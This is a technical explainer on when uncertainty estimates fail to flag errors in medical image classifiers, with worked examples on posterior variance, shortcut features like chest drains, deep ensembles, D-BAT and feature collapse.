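| Larger values of a feature that varied in training | Unusually bright photographs | Rises, but only slightly if there was much training data |
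| Change in a feature that never varied in training | Light in a corner that was always black | Can rise sharply |
| Systematic model bias | A straight line fitted to a curved relation | None from the bias itself |

The second row matters for large medical datasets. In the one-weight model, moving from x = 2 to x = 10 raises the standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.0. With a hundred times as much training data, the standard deviation at x = 10 is only 0.1, which is lower than the 0.2 that the smaller dataset gives for an ordinary case at x = 2. That confidence is justified if the straight line continues beyond the training range, but the variance is just as low if it does not.

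*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) trained a model on one group of patients and applied it to another. For three measures of the disease, epistemic uncertainty was moderately higher in the new group, at 1.21 to 1.47 times its level in the first, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed by less than 10%. The study filled in some of the new patients' test scores with averages, which made these patients look more typical and probably limited the increase. Referral needs the most uncertain forecasts to be the worst ones, and a higher group average does not establish that.

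*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that whether such a rise occurs depends on the method, because most ways of estimating uncertainty are calibrated only for data that resemble the training data.

### Inputs that training left undetermined

Posterior variance works best as a warning when a new device changes something that was constant in training. For example, the one-weight model could have a second feature whose value is 0 in every training case and whose weight has a prior variance of 1. Training provides no information about this weight, so its variance stays at 1. If a new camera gives the feature a value of 3, the variance of the prediction at x = (2, 3) is 4 × 0.01 + 9 × 1 = 9.04. The standard deviation rises from 0.2 to 3.0, and the case goes to a human. The mean prediction stays the same because the second weight has a mean of 0.

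Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, prove a similar result for neural networks. They use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which some pixels near the edge are black, with intensity 0, in every training image. Their argument about these "dead pixels" has three steps:

1. The first layer multiplies each pixel's intensity by a weight. For a dead pixel the product is 0 whatever the weight.
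2. The weight therefore has no effect on how well the network fits the training labels.
3. If the prior treats the weight as independent of all the others, Bayes' rule leaves its distribution unchanged, so the posterior equals the prior.

The same result holds for any weighted sum of pixels that is constant across the training images. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, the sum has to be constant for every filter-sized patch.

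In many neural networks, unlike in linear regression, noise in a dead pixel also changes the average prediction. Bayesian averaging passes each image through many networks drawn from the posterior, each with a different random weight for that pixel. If noise brightens the pixel, each network adds a different random amount to its first-layer units. These amounts cancel on average in a linear model, but many neural networks use units that replace negative values with 0, so the positive and negative amounts no longer cancel.

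The loss of accuracy can be large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Bayesian averaging beat standard training by more than 5 percentage points on ordinary test images, but on the most heavily pixelated versions its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for standard training. The averaging used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that follows the true posterior much more closely than Monte Carlo dropout does, so a crude approximation is unlikely to explain the failure.

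Izmailov and colleagues tested their explanation by adding noise to the MNIST digits in selected directions, each a weighted combination of pixels. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation in the training digits worsened the Bayesian average's performance but had little effect on the standard network. The two methods were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

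Standard training does not account for the undetermined directions because it finds only the single most probable set of weights. A dead pixel's weight does not affect the fit, so the prior alone determines it. The usual prior is highest at 0 and acts as a penalty on large weights, which pulls the unused weight toward 0 and leaves the pixel with almost no influence on the output.

If the weight is exactly 0, an image with a bright corner gets the same output as one with a black corner. This protects accuracy but also removes any warning that the input has changed. Izmailov and colleagues give the same explanation for the robustness of deep ensembles, since each member is an ordinary trained network. By this reasoning, the bright corner would not change any member's output, so it would not make the members disagree. Real networks may deviate somewhat from this ideal because, without the penalty,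 unused weights keep their small random starting values, which differ from member to member.

The researchers' fix involves a similar trade-off. They gave the weights a low prior variance in directions where the training images hardly varied, which raised a convolutional network's accuracy on noisy digits from 33% to 58%. In the two-feature example, lowering the second weight's prior variance from 1 to 0.01 would cut the standard deviation for the new camera from 3.0 to 0.36. Any one plausible model's prediction would be more stable, but the smaller standard deviation would make the unfamiliar input harder to notice.

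Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and the probability given to the correct label. We can't tell from these measures whether the wrong predictions had the lowest confidence, so it is unclear how well referral would have caught the Bayesian networks' extra errors.

### A narrow posterior around a wrong answer

As training data accumulate, the posterior normally contracts, meaning that fewer weight settings remain plausible and the variance falls. In the dead-pixel case, it does not contract in some directions. The opposite problem occurs when a model cannot represent the true relation. Its posterior then contracts around a wrong answer, so the variance becomes small but the error does not. Izmailov and colleagues distinguish the two problems. They note that standard training had found a good solution, so their networks could represent one.

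Suppose the true relation is y = x², but the model fits a straight line through the origin. The training inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best slope is 0.75, and with 300 training cases the slope's posterior standard deviation is about 0.01. Within the training range, the line is never off by more than 0.25. At a new site with x = 2, the model predicts 1.5 where the correct value is 4. The prediction's posterior standard deviation is only about 0.02, so the error of 2.5 is about 125 standard deviations. With 30,000 training cases, the error would be the same and the standard deviation ten times smaller.

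This is pure covariate shift, so a model can be badly wrong at a new site with almost no posterior variance even when the labels keep their meaning. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on wind power forecasting, adds a separate bias term to the usual formula for this reason, but says the term is difficult to quantify.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that neural networks also have this problem, even though they can represent curves. Training on limited data requires regularization, such as weight penalties or early stopping, which favors simple functions. Training may therefore miss the true function in the same way every time, even if the network could represent it. The paper distinguishes five sources of epistemic uncertainty, which the table compares with what a deep ensemble's disagreement captures.

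| Source | Meaning | In the ensemble's disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | Even the best model of the chosen type differs from the truth | No |
| Estimation bias | Trained models differ on average from the best model of that type | No |
| Data uncertainty | Another sample of training cases would have given another model | No, since all members share one dataset |
| Procedural uncertainty | Other random starting weights would have given another model | Yes |
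| Distributional uncertainty | The data in use differ from the training data | Only if the members happen to disagree on the new data |

The argument rests on a standard decomposition. For squared error it reads

expected error = noise + bias² + variance,

where bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true mean, and variance is the spread of predictions around their average. Jiménez and colleagues use a general version that also covers errors in predicted probabilities. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate the variance, or part of it. They cannot include the bias, because calculating it requires the truth.

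For the earlier example with slopes of 1 and −1, the same arithmetic gives an expected squared error at the new site of 1 + 15.8 + 0.04, or about 16.9, while the model's own total is 1.04. Nearly all of the difference is bias caused by the change of relation.

### A deep ensemble that stays confident where it fits badly

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate the problem with simulated data. The true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where there is a lot. They trained an ensemble of ten networks, each predicting a mean and a noise variance. On the left, the networks smoothed over the oscillations and the ensemble's prediction was wrong, but its members largely agreed, so epistemic uncertainty stayed low.

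In the ensemble, the misfit instead raised the estimated noise variance. A network that estimates noise variance from the training data is expected to learn the true noise variance plus the squared error of its predicted mean. In this example, total uncertainty would therefore give some warning where epistemic uncertainty gives none. But this works only if the misfit appears in the training data, because errors that first arise at a new site can't affect the learned noise variance.

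The experiment also covered several other methods. With 100 training cases, some of the averages over the test set were as follows.

| Method | Epistemic variance | Its square root | Deviation from the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.2 | 2.1 | 0.13 |

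The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around one trained network. Variance is in squared units, so a fair comparison uses its square root. With that correction, the ensemble's typical spread was about half its typical deviation, a much smaller gap than the raw figures of 0.007 and 0.15 suggest.

The two Bayesian methods at the bottom erred in the other direction, with a spread many times larger than the deviation. Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the methods failing to learn the curve from so few cases. They also recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. That advice suits the ensemble and dropout but not these two methods.

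To measure how much variance the ensemble missed, the researchers generated 20 new training sets and trained ten networks on each. The variance across all 200 networks was 0.041, nearly six times the ensemble's estimate. The gap was smaller for New York taxi trips, where the variance across 500 networks was about 0.013 and the ensemble's estimate was 0.008. The variance from random starting weights alone was about 0.010, close to the ensemble's estimate.

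The simulations use regression with a single input and test bias on familiar data rather than a change of site. They show that low disagreement can coexist with large errors, but they cannot show how often this happens in medical images.

Hoarau (2026) offers a partial reply in *Can we trust our models?*. A method's probabilities may still be right on average for similar cases, even if no method can measure the bias for an individual case. Hoarau calls a two-class method epistemically calibrated if its probabilities are right on average in every group of cases with the same set of plausible predictions. If the average prediction in such a group is an 80% chance of disease, then 80% of the cases must have the disease, whether the plausible predictions are close together or far apart.

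Hoarau proves that if a method is epistemically calibrated, the spread of its predictions carries no information about the label beyond what the average provides. The chance of an error would then depend only on the average prediction, so referral by posterior variance could not improve on referral by the softmax confidence of that average. If variance does improve on it, the method is not epistemically calibrated. Epistemic calibration is also specific to a population of cases, so passing the test at the old clinic does not guarantee passing it at the new one.

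### Predicting the error instead of the variance

If variance omits bias, an obvious alternative is to predict the error itself. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the model's expected loss on a case minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve. For squared error, this is the squared gap between the prediction and the true mean, so it includes bias. Their method, Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction, works as follows for a finished model:

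1. Run the model on labeled cases that it did not see in training.
2. Calculate its loss on each case.
3. Train a second model to predict this loss from the input.
4. Subtract an estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty, if one is available.

Jiménez and colleagues accept that this approach is robust to model bias. In the example of the straight line and the curve, labeled cases from the old site would show that the line is 0.25 too low at x = 1, an error the posterior variance would never show.

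Step 1 needs labels, which is a problem at a new site. In the example where the slope changes from 1 to −1, labeled cases from the old site give an excess risk close to 0 at x = 2. The second model would also predict a value close to 0 at the new site, where the true excess risk is 15.8. The second model could learn the correct value from labeled cases at the new site, but those labels would also show that the slope should be −1.

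Any classifier's probabilities imply an estimate of its own loss. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that a second model can improve on this estimate only if the probabilities are miscalibrated within some group of cases that the second model can pick out. Finding errors this way therefore also identifies a fault in the classifier that someone could try to correct. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies this result to referral, linking the gap between real and ideal performance to how well a model can predict its own mistakes.

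Predicting errors may still be useful when a clinic cannot retrain the classifier or has information that the classifier lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an outside developer's X-ray model but also has doctors' observations and patients' medical histories. The hospital could use this extra information to predict the model's errors, but it would need labeled cases to learn how.

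Without labels from the new site, the second model has to generalize from errors on other data. Lahlou and colleagues give it two extra inputs to help, an estimate of how common similar cases are in the training data and a measure of model variance. To imitate unfamiliar data, they hold out some classes during training and record the errors on them. The second model can then learn that unusual cases tend to have large errors.

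In a test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, this approach's predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.43 with actual loss, compared with 0.38 for a deep ensemble and 0.29 for Monte Carlo dropout. It was no better than the ensemble at separating house numbers from ordinary test images, since both had an AUROC of 0.93. House numbers belong to none of the classifier's classes, so every confident prediction on them is wrong, whereas most images from a new clinic still belong to one of a medical classifier's classes.

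The method can therefore help at an unlabeled site if errors there show the same signs of unfamiliarity as errors in the earlier data. It cannot detect the change of slope, because a case with x = 2 looks equally familiar at both sites.

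## Shortcut features: when the model is confident for the wrong reason

In the changed-slope example, the same input had a different correct answer at the new site. This can happen with medical images even if the disease looks the same everywhere, because a classifier may rely on something that merely accompanies the disease. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can find many pneumothorax patients by detecting it. The classifier then tends to miss patients without a drain, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

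The drain is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces such cues to correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between drains and collapsed lungs, and to correlations that come from how people collected the data. For example, if a hospital X-rays its sickest patients on one scanner, that scanner's image noise will predict disease in the hospital's data and perhaps nowhere else.

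### Why training favors the easy cue

A network could ignore the drain and learn what a collapsed lung looks like. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains why networks often don't by distinguishing a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily the network can extract it from the input.

Availability matters because, in a simple linear model, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the strength of its input. Suppose a cue and a disease sign always occur together, but the cue's signal is twice as strong. The cue's weight then grows twice as fast, and because it multiplies a signal twice as strong, the cue's contribution to the logit grows four times as fast. Once the two contributions together fit the training labels, learning nearly stops, and the cue accounts for four fifths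 of the logit.

Hermann and colleagues tested the trade-off on artificial data with two features, a "core" feature that indicated the right class 90% of the time and a potential shortcut whose reliability and signal strength they varied. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically optimal classifier. When the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong as the core feature's, networks relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, even though it was right only 85% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks.

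Linear models had little bias in these experiments because the two features sometimes disagreed, so the data determined the best weights regardless of signal strength. If the features always agree, as in the example above, the data cannot correct the bias even in a linear model.

The bias also appeared in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify pictures containing a circle and a square whose colors carried the two features. The network relied more on the larger shape even when that shape was the less reliable guide. This may help explain why classifiers often use the background of a photograph instead of the object. The experiments measured which feature determined the network's decisions but did not measure how confident the network was when it was wrong.

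### How one strong cue produces a silent error

Code the disease sign and the cue as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and suppose that training has produced

logit = 1 × disease sign + 4 × cue.

| Disease sign | Cue | Logit | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 5 | diseased | 99.3% |
| present | absent | −3 | healthy | 95.3% |
| absent | present | 3 | diseased | 95.3% |
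| absent | absent | −5 | healthy | 99.3% |

The second row describes a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain. The classifier detects the sign of disease, but the absence of a drain outweighs it, so the classifier predicts no collapsed lung with at least 90% confidence. A clinic that refers only cases below 90% confidence accepts the prediction and sends the patient home.

Confidence is slightly lower when the sign and the cue conflict, so a 96% threshold would catch this error. But real images contain many other features, so scores within each row would vary enough for the rows to overlap. The clinic would also need a reason to set such a strict threshold, and it may not find one in data from the training site.

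Whether a Bayesian method or an ensemble would give a better warning depends on how often the sign and the cue conflicted in the training data.

### If the sign and the cue always coincide in training

Suppose every training patient has either both the sign and the cue or neither, and 99.3% of those with both have the disease. With enough data, training fixes the combined contribution of the two features at 5. The split between them doesn't affect the prediction for any training patient, but it determines the prediction for a patient who has the sign without the cue.

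| Contribution of sign | Contribution of cue | Logit if both are present | Logit for sign without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

An exact Bayesian posterior includes all these possibilities. The difference between sign and cue is zero in every training case, so the posterior for its weight equals the prior, as with the dead pixels. Suppose the cue's signal is twice as strong as the sign's and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 2. For the patient without the cue, the logit then has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of about 3.6. About one in five plausible models classifies the patient as diseased. The averaged probability of "healthy" is about 77%, which is low enough for referral.

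Ordinary training produces only one division. The usual penalty on large weights removes any weight on the combination that never varied, as in the dead-pixel analysis by Izmailov and colleagues. Here the contributions become 1 and 4, so the network outputs a logit of −3 with no sign that other divisions were possible. Networks trained from different random starts would reach almost the same division, so an ensemble of them would be as confident as a single network.

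Networks trained from different random starts can all learn the same shortcut. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) built images from four blocks, each showing a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing or a small photograph of an object. In training, each block alone was enough to determine the label. To find out which blocks a network had learned to use, they tested it on images where only one block matched the label and the other three were random. They trained 32 networks from different random starts and repeated the experiment five times. All the networks used only the handwritten digit. The best of them reached 99.7% accuracy when the digit was informative, but none did better than chance when the label depended on another block. The team reported accuracy, not confidence, but if every member of an ensemble responds only to the digit,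 the members will probably agree even when the digit is misleading.

### If the cue is usually right but not always

Medical cues are rarely perfect, and neither are visible signs of disease. Suppose that the sign matches the diagnosis in 73.1% of training patients and the cue in 98.2%, that their errors are independent, and that half of the patients are diseased. The ideal contribution of each feature is then the logarithm of its odds of being right:

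- for the sign, ln(0.731/0.269) = 1;
- for the cue, ln(0.982/0.018) = 4.

With these numbers, the classifier that misses the patient without a drain is the best possible one for the training hospitals. Among 10,000 training patients, the sign and the cue conflict in about 2,770. The cue is right in about 2,640 of those cases, or 95%, so the classifier's 95% confidence in them is calibrated.

The conflicts also remove most of the uncertainty that an exact posterior would otherwise have. With 10,000 patients, the standard deviation of the logit for a patient with the sign but not the cue is only about 0.1, compared with 3.6 when the features always coincided. The predictions of ensemble members trained on these data would therefore differ little.

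Suppose that at a new hospital the cue is equally common in healthy and diseased patients. The classifier's predictions still follow the cue, so half of them are wrong. But every confidence score is still either 95.3% or 99.3%, so a threshold of 90% refers nobody. Raising it to 96% refers half of the patients but leaves 27% of the accepted predictions wrong. Posterior variance doesn't reveal the problem either, because, as with the changed slope, the relationship between the inputs and disease has changed but every combination of sign and cue was common in training.

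A better approximation to the Bayesian posterior could therefore help in the case where the cue never failed, but not in this one.

### Chest drains and missed disease

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that a network trained to detect pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.94 on images with chest drains and 0.77 on those without. AUROC measures how well the network ranked patients, so these figures don't show how confident it was in its mistakes.

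Jones and colleagues ran the most direct test of referral, using 156,848 X-rays from CheXpert to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, which doctors also commonly treat with chest tubes. They divided patients into four groups by whether they had an effusion and whether they had a tube or other support device. They were most concerned about patients with an effusion but no device, who may be untreated. As the referral rate rose, average accuracy on the accepted cases improved, but accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

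To judge whether referral treated the groups equally, Jones and colleagues compared the real system with a hypothetical one that, at each threshold, kept the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but drew them at random from all patients, regardless of group. The worst group's accuracy was lower under the real system at every threshold, and that group had a disproportionate share of the confident errors. Results with Monte Carlo dropout were similar. Training the classifier to minimize the loss of whichever group was doing worst largely removed the problem, but this requires group labels in the training data.

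Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, explain the confident errors in terms of calibration. Standard training tends to calibrate a classifier within each group it can recognize, so its predictions reflect how common pneumothorax was among training patients with and without drains. In their training data, 75% of patients with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 25% of the others. A drain therefore triples the odds of pneumothorax, and its absence divides them by three. If drains and pneumothorax are unrelated in new data, the predicted probability is too high for patients with drains and too low for those without.

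A reliability diagram confirmed this pattern for a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large pretrained medical imaging network. Kina and Petersen call the classifier "under-confident" in patients without drains, meaning that it underestimates their probability of disease. For referral purposes, it is therefore overconfident that these patients are healthy.

Their proposed correction recalibrates each group separately, as if disease were equally common in both. Suppose the classifier gives a patient without a drain an 8% probability of disease. It is 92% confident that the patient is healthy, so a clinic with a 90% confidence threshold accepts the prediction. Removing the influence of the missing drain triples the odds of disease, which raises the probability to about 21%. Confidence that the patient is healthy falls to 79%, so the clinic refers the patient to a specialist.

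Kina and Petersen measured diagnostic AUROC in two sets of CheXpert patients but did not test referral. In the "aligned" set, diseased patients had drains and healthy patients did not. In the "misaligned" set, healthy patients had drains and diseased patients did not.

| Network | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, fully trained | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
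| MedSigLIP, pretrained and frozen | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight, pretrained and frozen | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

DenseNet-121's AUROC of 0.23, much worse than guessing, means that it usually gave healthy patients with drains a higher probability of disease than diseased patients without them. The recovery to 0.73 shows that it had also learned real signs of disease, which the drain had outweighed. For the two frozen networks, the misaligned patients became easier to rank than the aligned ones, which suggests that the correction overshot.

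The CheXpert test set had only 100 images, and most drain labels came from another classifier. That classifier had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images, though the researchers kept only its most confident labels. The correction also recalibrates by group, so a clinic can't use it without knowing that drains are a shortcut and whether each new patient has one.

### Hospital and scanner signatures

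A scanner or hospital can leave a pattern in every image it produces, and this pattern may be invisible to a radiologist. Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and that a network could identify the hospital an X-ray came from very accurately. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues found that classifiers for COVID-19 relied on text markers and other features outside the lungs. Neither study tested whether low confidence would have flagged the errors.

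In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in MedCLIP, a network pretrained on chest X-rays and medical text. They kept its image-processing layers fixed and trained 17 small classifiers, called probes, to predict disease from the information available at successive depths. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that noise spread across the image affects confidence in early layers, while a localized mark affects it in later layers.

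For pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, the final probe had an AUROC of 0.84 in patients with chest drains and 0.81 in those without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. The probe was overconfident in both groups but slightly better calibrated for patients with drains. Confidence stayed low through the first 13 of the network's 16 blocks, then rose most for patients with pneumothorax, whether or not they had drains. Pedersen and colleagues consider this late rise consistent with a localized shortcut. But a collapsed lung is also localized, so the disease itself could explain the rise. The confidence curves also combine right and wrong predictions, so they do not show how many errors uncertainty-based referral would miss.

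The scanner comparison used PadChest, a Spanish collection with images from two manufacturers, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. Pneumothorax was present in 219 of about 34,400 training images from Philips scanners and in 29 of about 34,700 from Imaging Dynamics, so a Philips image was nearly eight times as likely to show the disease. If the scanner provided no other information, an ideal classifier for these data would give Philips images a logit about 2 higher. At a hospital where scanner and disease were unrelated, the same adjustment could cause false alarms on Philips images and missed cases on Imaging Dynamics images.

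Confidence for pneumothorax rose early in the network, as it had with artificial noise. This is consistent with a scanner signature, but the Imaging Dynamics test images included only four patients with pneumothorax. The images also had a letter "R" in the corner, which could itself be a shortcut. For an enlarged heart, which was much more common, the curves for the two scanners were similar and calibration hardly differed.

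Label errors weaken the evidence further. Software generated the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and of five images the researchers checked, three contained a drain despite being labeled "no drain". The study shows that a pretrained medical network can be overconfident, but not how much of the overconfidence comes from drains or scanners.

### Colored digits that made ensembles disagree

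Strong shortcuts do not always make the members of an ensemble agree. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained ensembles of three small networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 9. In some experiments they colored the training images red, green or blue according to class. They then tested the ensembles on uncolored images of the digit 0, which belongs to none of the classes.

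When 95% or 100% of the training images were colored, each network was nearly certain of its prediction, but the networks within an ensemble disagreed almost as much as possible. Mutual information was therefore close to its maximum (ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, for three classes), and any reasonable threshold would trigger referral. For ensembles trained without color, mutual information on the same zeros was much lower.

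The test images explain much of this result. When every training image was colored, nothing in training determined how a network that relied on color should respond to an uncolored image, so each could extrapolate differently. Chest X-rays without a drain, by contrast, are common in training, and most of them show patients without a collapsed lung, so every network in an ensemble can learn to associate the missing drain with health.

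A closer analogy would be a 7 colored red, the color of the class for digits 1 to 3, because a familiar cue would then appear on a digit from a different class. Networks that had all learned the same color code would assign the 7 to the wrong class with high confidence and little disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues did not run this test.

They did test the ensembles on uncolored digits from the three training classes. Accuracy was 41% after training with perfect color cues, compared with 97% after training without color. Disagreement was generally lower than on the zeros, but still high for the ensemble trained with perfect color cues. The plots for both tests show only the least confident 20% of predictions, so they leave out the confident predictions, where silent errors would be.

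Coloring a single pixel caused less disagreement among the networks than coloring the whole image, and when this pixel perfectly predicted the class, the networks began to agree more as training continued. Wimmer and colleagues caution that networks may all learn the same shortcut and therefore not disagree. This happened in the experiment by Teney and colleagues, where 32 networks relied on the handwritten digit.

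### Training models to disagree

If separately trained networks tend to find the same shortcut, one remedy is to make disagreement part of the training. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method called D-BAT for this purpose. It uses labeled training images and a separate set of unlabeled images, for example from another hospital:

1. Train one model in the usual way.
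2. Train another model to fit the same labels, with a penalty for agreeing with the earlier model on the unlabeled images.
3. Average the two models' predictions, or choose one of the models if labeled cases from the new site are available.

For two classes, the penalty on an unlabeled image is

−ln[p₁(healthy) × p₂(diseased) + p₁(diseased) × p₂(healthy)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. The expression in brackets is the chance that two labels would differ if one were drawn at random from each model's prediction. Suppose the earlier model is 95.3% confident that the patient without a drain is healthy. If the new model gives the same probability, the penalty is 2.40. If it is equally confident that the patient is diseased, the penalty is only 0.09. The average of the two predictions is then 50%, and the patient goes to a specialist.

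Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the method works in an idealized case with two features that always coincide in training. If the existing model uses only one of them, the new model learns to use only the other. The proof requires unlabeled data in which the features occur in different combinations.

When the cue is usually right and the disease sign is noisy, achieving diversity by giving up the cue raises the training loss. In the earlier example, the average loss is 0.08 nats for a model that uses both features and 0.58 for one without the cue. Whether the new model gives up the cue therefore depends on the weight of the disagreement penalty.

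On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection from several hospitals, D-BAT improved accuracy considerably.

| Unlabeled images | Better single model, standard | Better single model, D-BAT | Ensemble, standard | Ensemble, D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the test hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 80.9% | 91.9% |
| From a different hospital | 80.3% | 88.8% | 80.9% | 85.9% |

These figures measure accuracy without referral. The evidence on confidence comes from photographs of everyday objects. The researchers trained ensembles on five classes from CIFAR-10 and tested them on unfamiliar images from another collection, CIFAR-100. Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout gave many of these images confidence scores above 90%, while most of D-BAT's scores were below 70%. All three methods were between 90% and 92% accurate on the familiar classes. The test shows that D-BAT can lower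 confidence on unfamiliar objects, but it did not include familiar objects with misleading cues.

D-BAT can also create a new shortcut. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that it fails when the new model can distinguish training images from unlabeled ones more easily than it can learn a different feature. The model can then fit the training labels and reverse its answers whenever an image appears to come from the unlabeled set. This is a serious risk with a new scanner because its images may be easy to recognize. The two models would then disagree about nearly every patient from that scanner, and the system would refer easy and difficult cases alike.

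Teney and colleagues avoid this problem by using no unlabeled images. They train many models together and penalize any two whose predictions respond to the same changes in the input. The penalty is the dot product of the two models' input gradients at the training images. An input gradient shows how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so the penalty pushes the models to rely on different features.

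In the experiment with four-block images, this produced models that used each of the blocks. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each collection when only one block was informative. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on images in which only that block was informative.

| Informative block | 32 ordinary models | 32 diverse models | Trained on that block |
|---|---|---|---|
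| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 81.8% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 69.2% | 77.4% |
| Object photograph | 50.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

Even in the diverse collections, more models relied on the easier blocks than on the harder ones. Teney and colleagues do not guarantee that any of the models will be robust. A collection with too few models may leave several cues mixed together, and one with too many may split a useful solution into parts.

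The diverse models were trained so that one good model could be chosen from them, not to measure disagreement. Choosing it requires information beyond the original training data, such as a small labeled set from the new site or an expert's judgment about which part of the image a model should use. Selection mattered in a test on pictures in four visual styles, where the models trained on three styles and then classified the fourth. The best diverse model averaged 84.2% accuracy, against 82.9% for the best ordinary one. Averaging all the diverse models gave only 82.5%, little better than the 82.0% from averaging ordinary models.

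For methods that use unlabeled data, the mix of cases in that data matters too. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compared D-BAT with DivDis, a similar method that makes the models' predictions statistically independent instead of opposed. Neither was best in every setting, and the results depended strongly on how often the cue and the correct label coincided in the unlabeled images. To estimate this for chest drains, a hospital would need labels showing which of its patients had a collapsed lung.

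## Feature collapse: when the network discards the signs that an input is unfamiliar

Confident errors can come from information a network discards, as well as from features it wrongly relies on, such as chest drains. Training rewards only the features that help to separate the classes, so a network may lose the information that would have shown an image to be unfamiliar. An image from a new camera can then have the same internal representation as an ordinary image from the old one. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this effect feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

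### How an unfamiliar image comes to look familiar

Suppose two numbers, a lesion reading and the amount of haze, describe each retinal photograph. At the training site, the lesion reading averages −1.5 in healthy eyes and 1.5 in diseased ones. Haze averages 0 in both groups, and both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Because haze doesn't help tell the groups apart, the network passes only the lesion reading to its last layer.

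A new camera takes hazy photographs, with haze readings around 6, and the haze hides the lesions in some diseased eyes. One of these eyes has a lesion reading of −1.5. Its readings differ from those of a typical healthy eye only in haze, so the classifier labels it healthy with 98.9% confidence.

An obvious alternative to softmax confidence is a score that measures how close the image's features are to those of the training images. The table compares three such scores for the hazy eye. The last comes from a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose variance rises from about 0 near the training data to 1 far from it.

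| Score for the hazy eye | Network keeps both numbers | Network drops haze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average healthy eye | 6 | 0 |
| Density, relative to its peak for healthy eyes | 1 in 66 million | 1 |
| Gaussian process variance | close to 1 | close to 0 |

If the network discards information about haze, all three scores look like those of a typical healthy eye. A Bayesian last layer has the same weakness. It computes variance with the linear regression formula, using the features in place of the input, so two images with identical features get the same variance.

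The haze caused the wrong diagnosis here by hiding the lesions, and feature collapse removed the warning that the image was unfamiliar. Whether a network should keep such information depends on what the information means. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give an example in which the label depends only on the first of two features. Both features are usually close to 0, but then a case arrives with the values 1 and 1,000. With the same training labels, the extreme second value would deserve attention if it were a medical measurement, but the network would be right to ignore it if it were the temperature on a distant planet.

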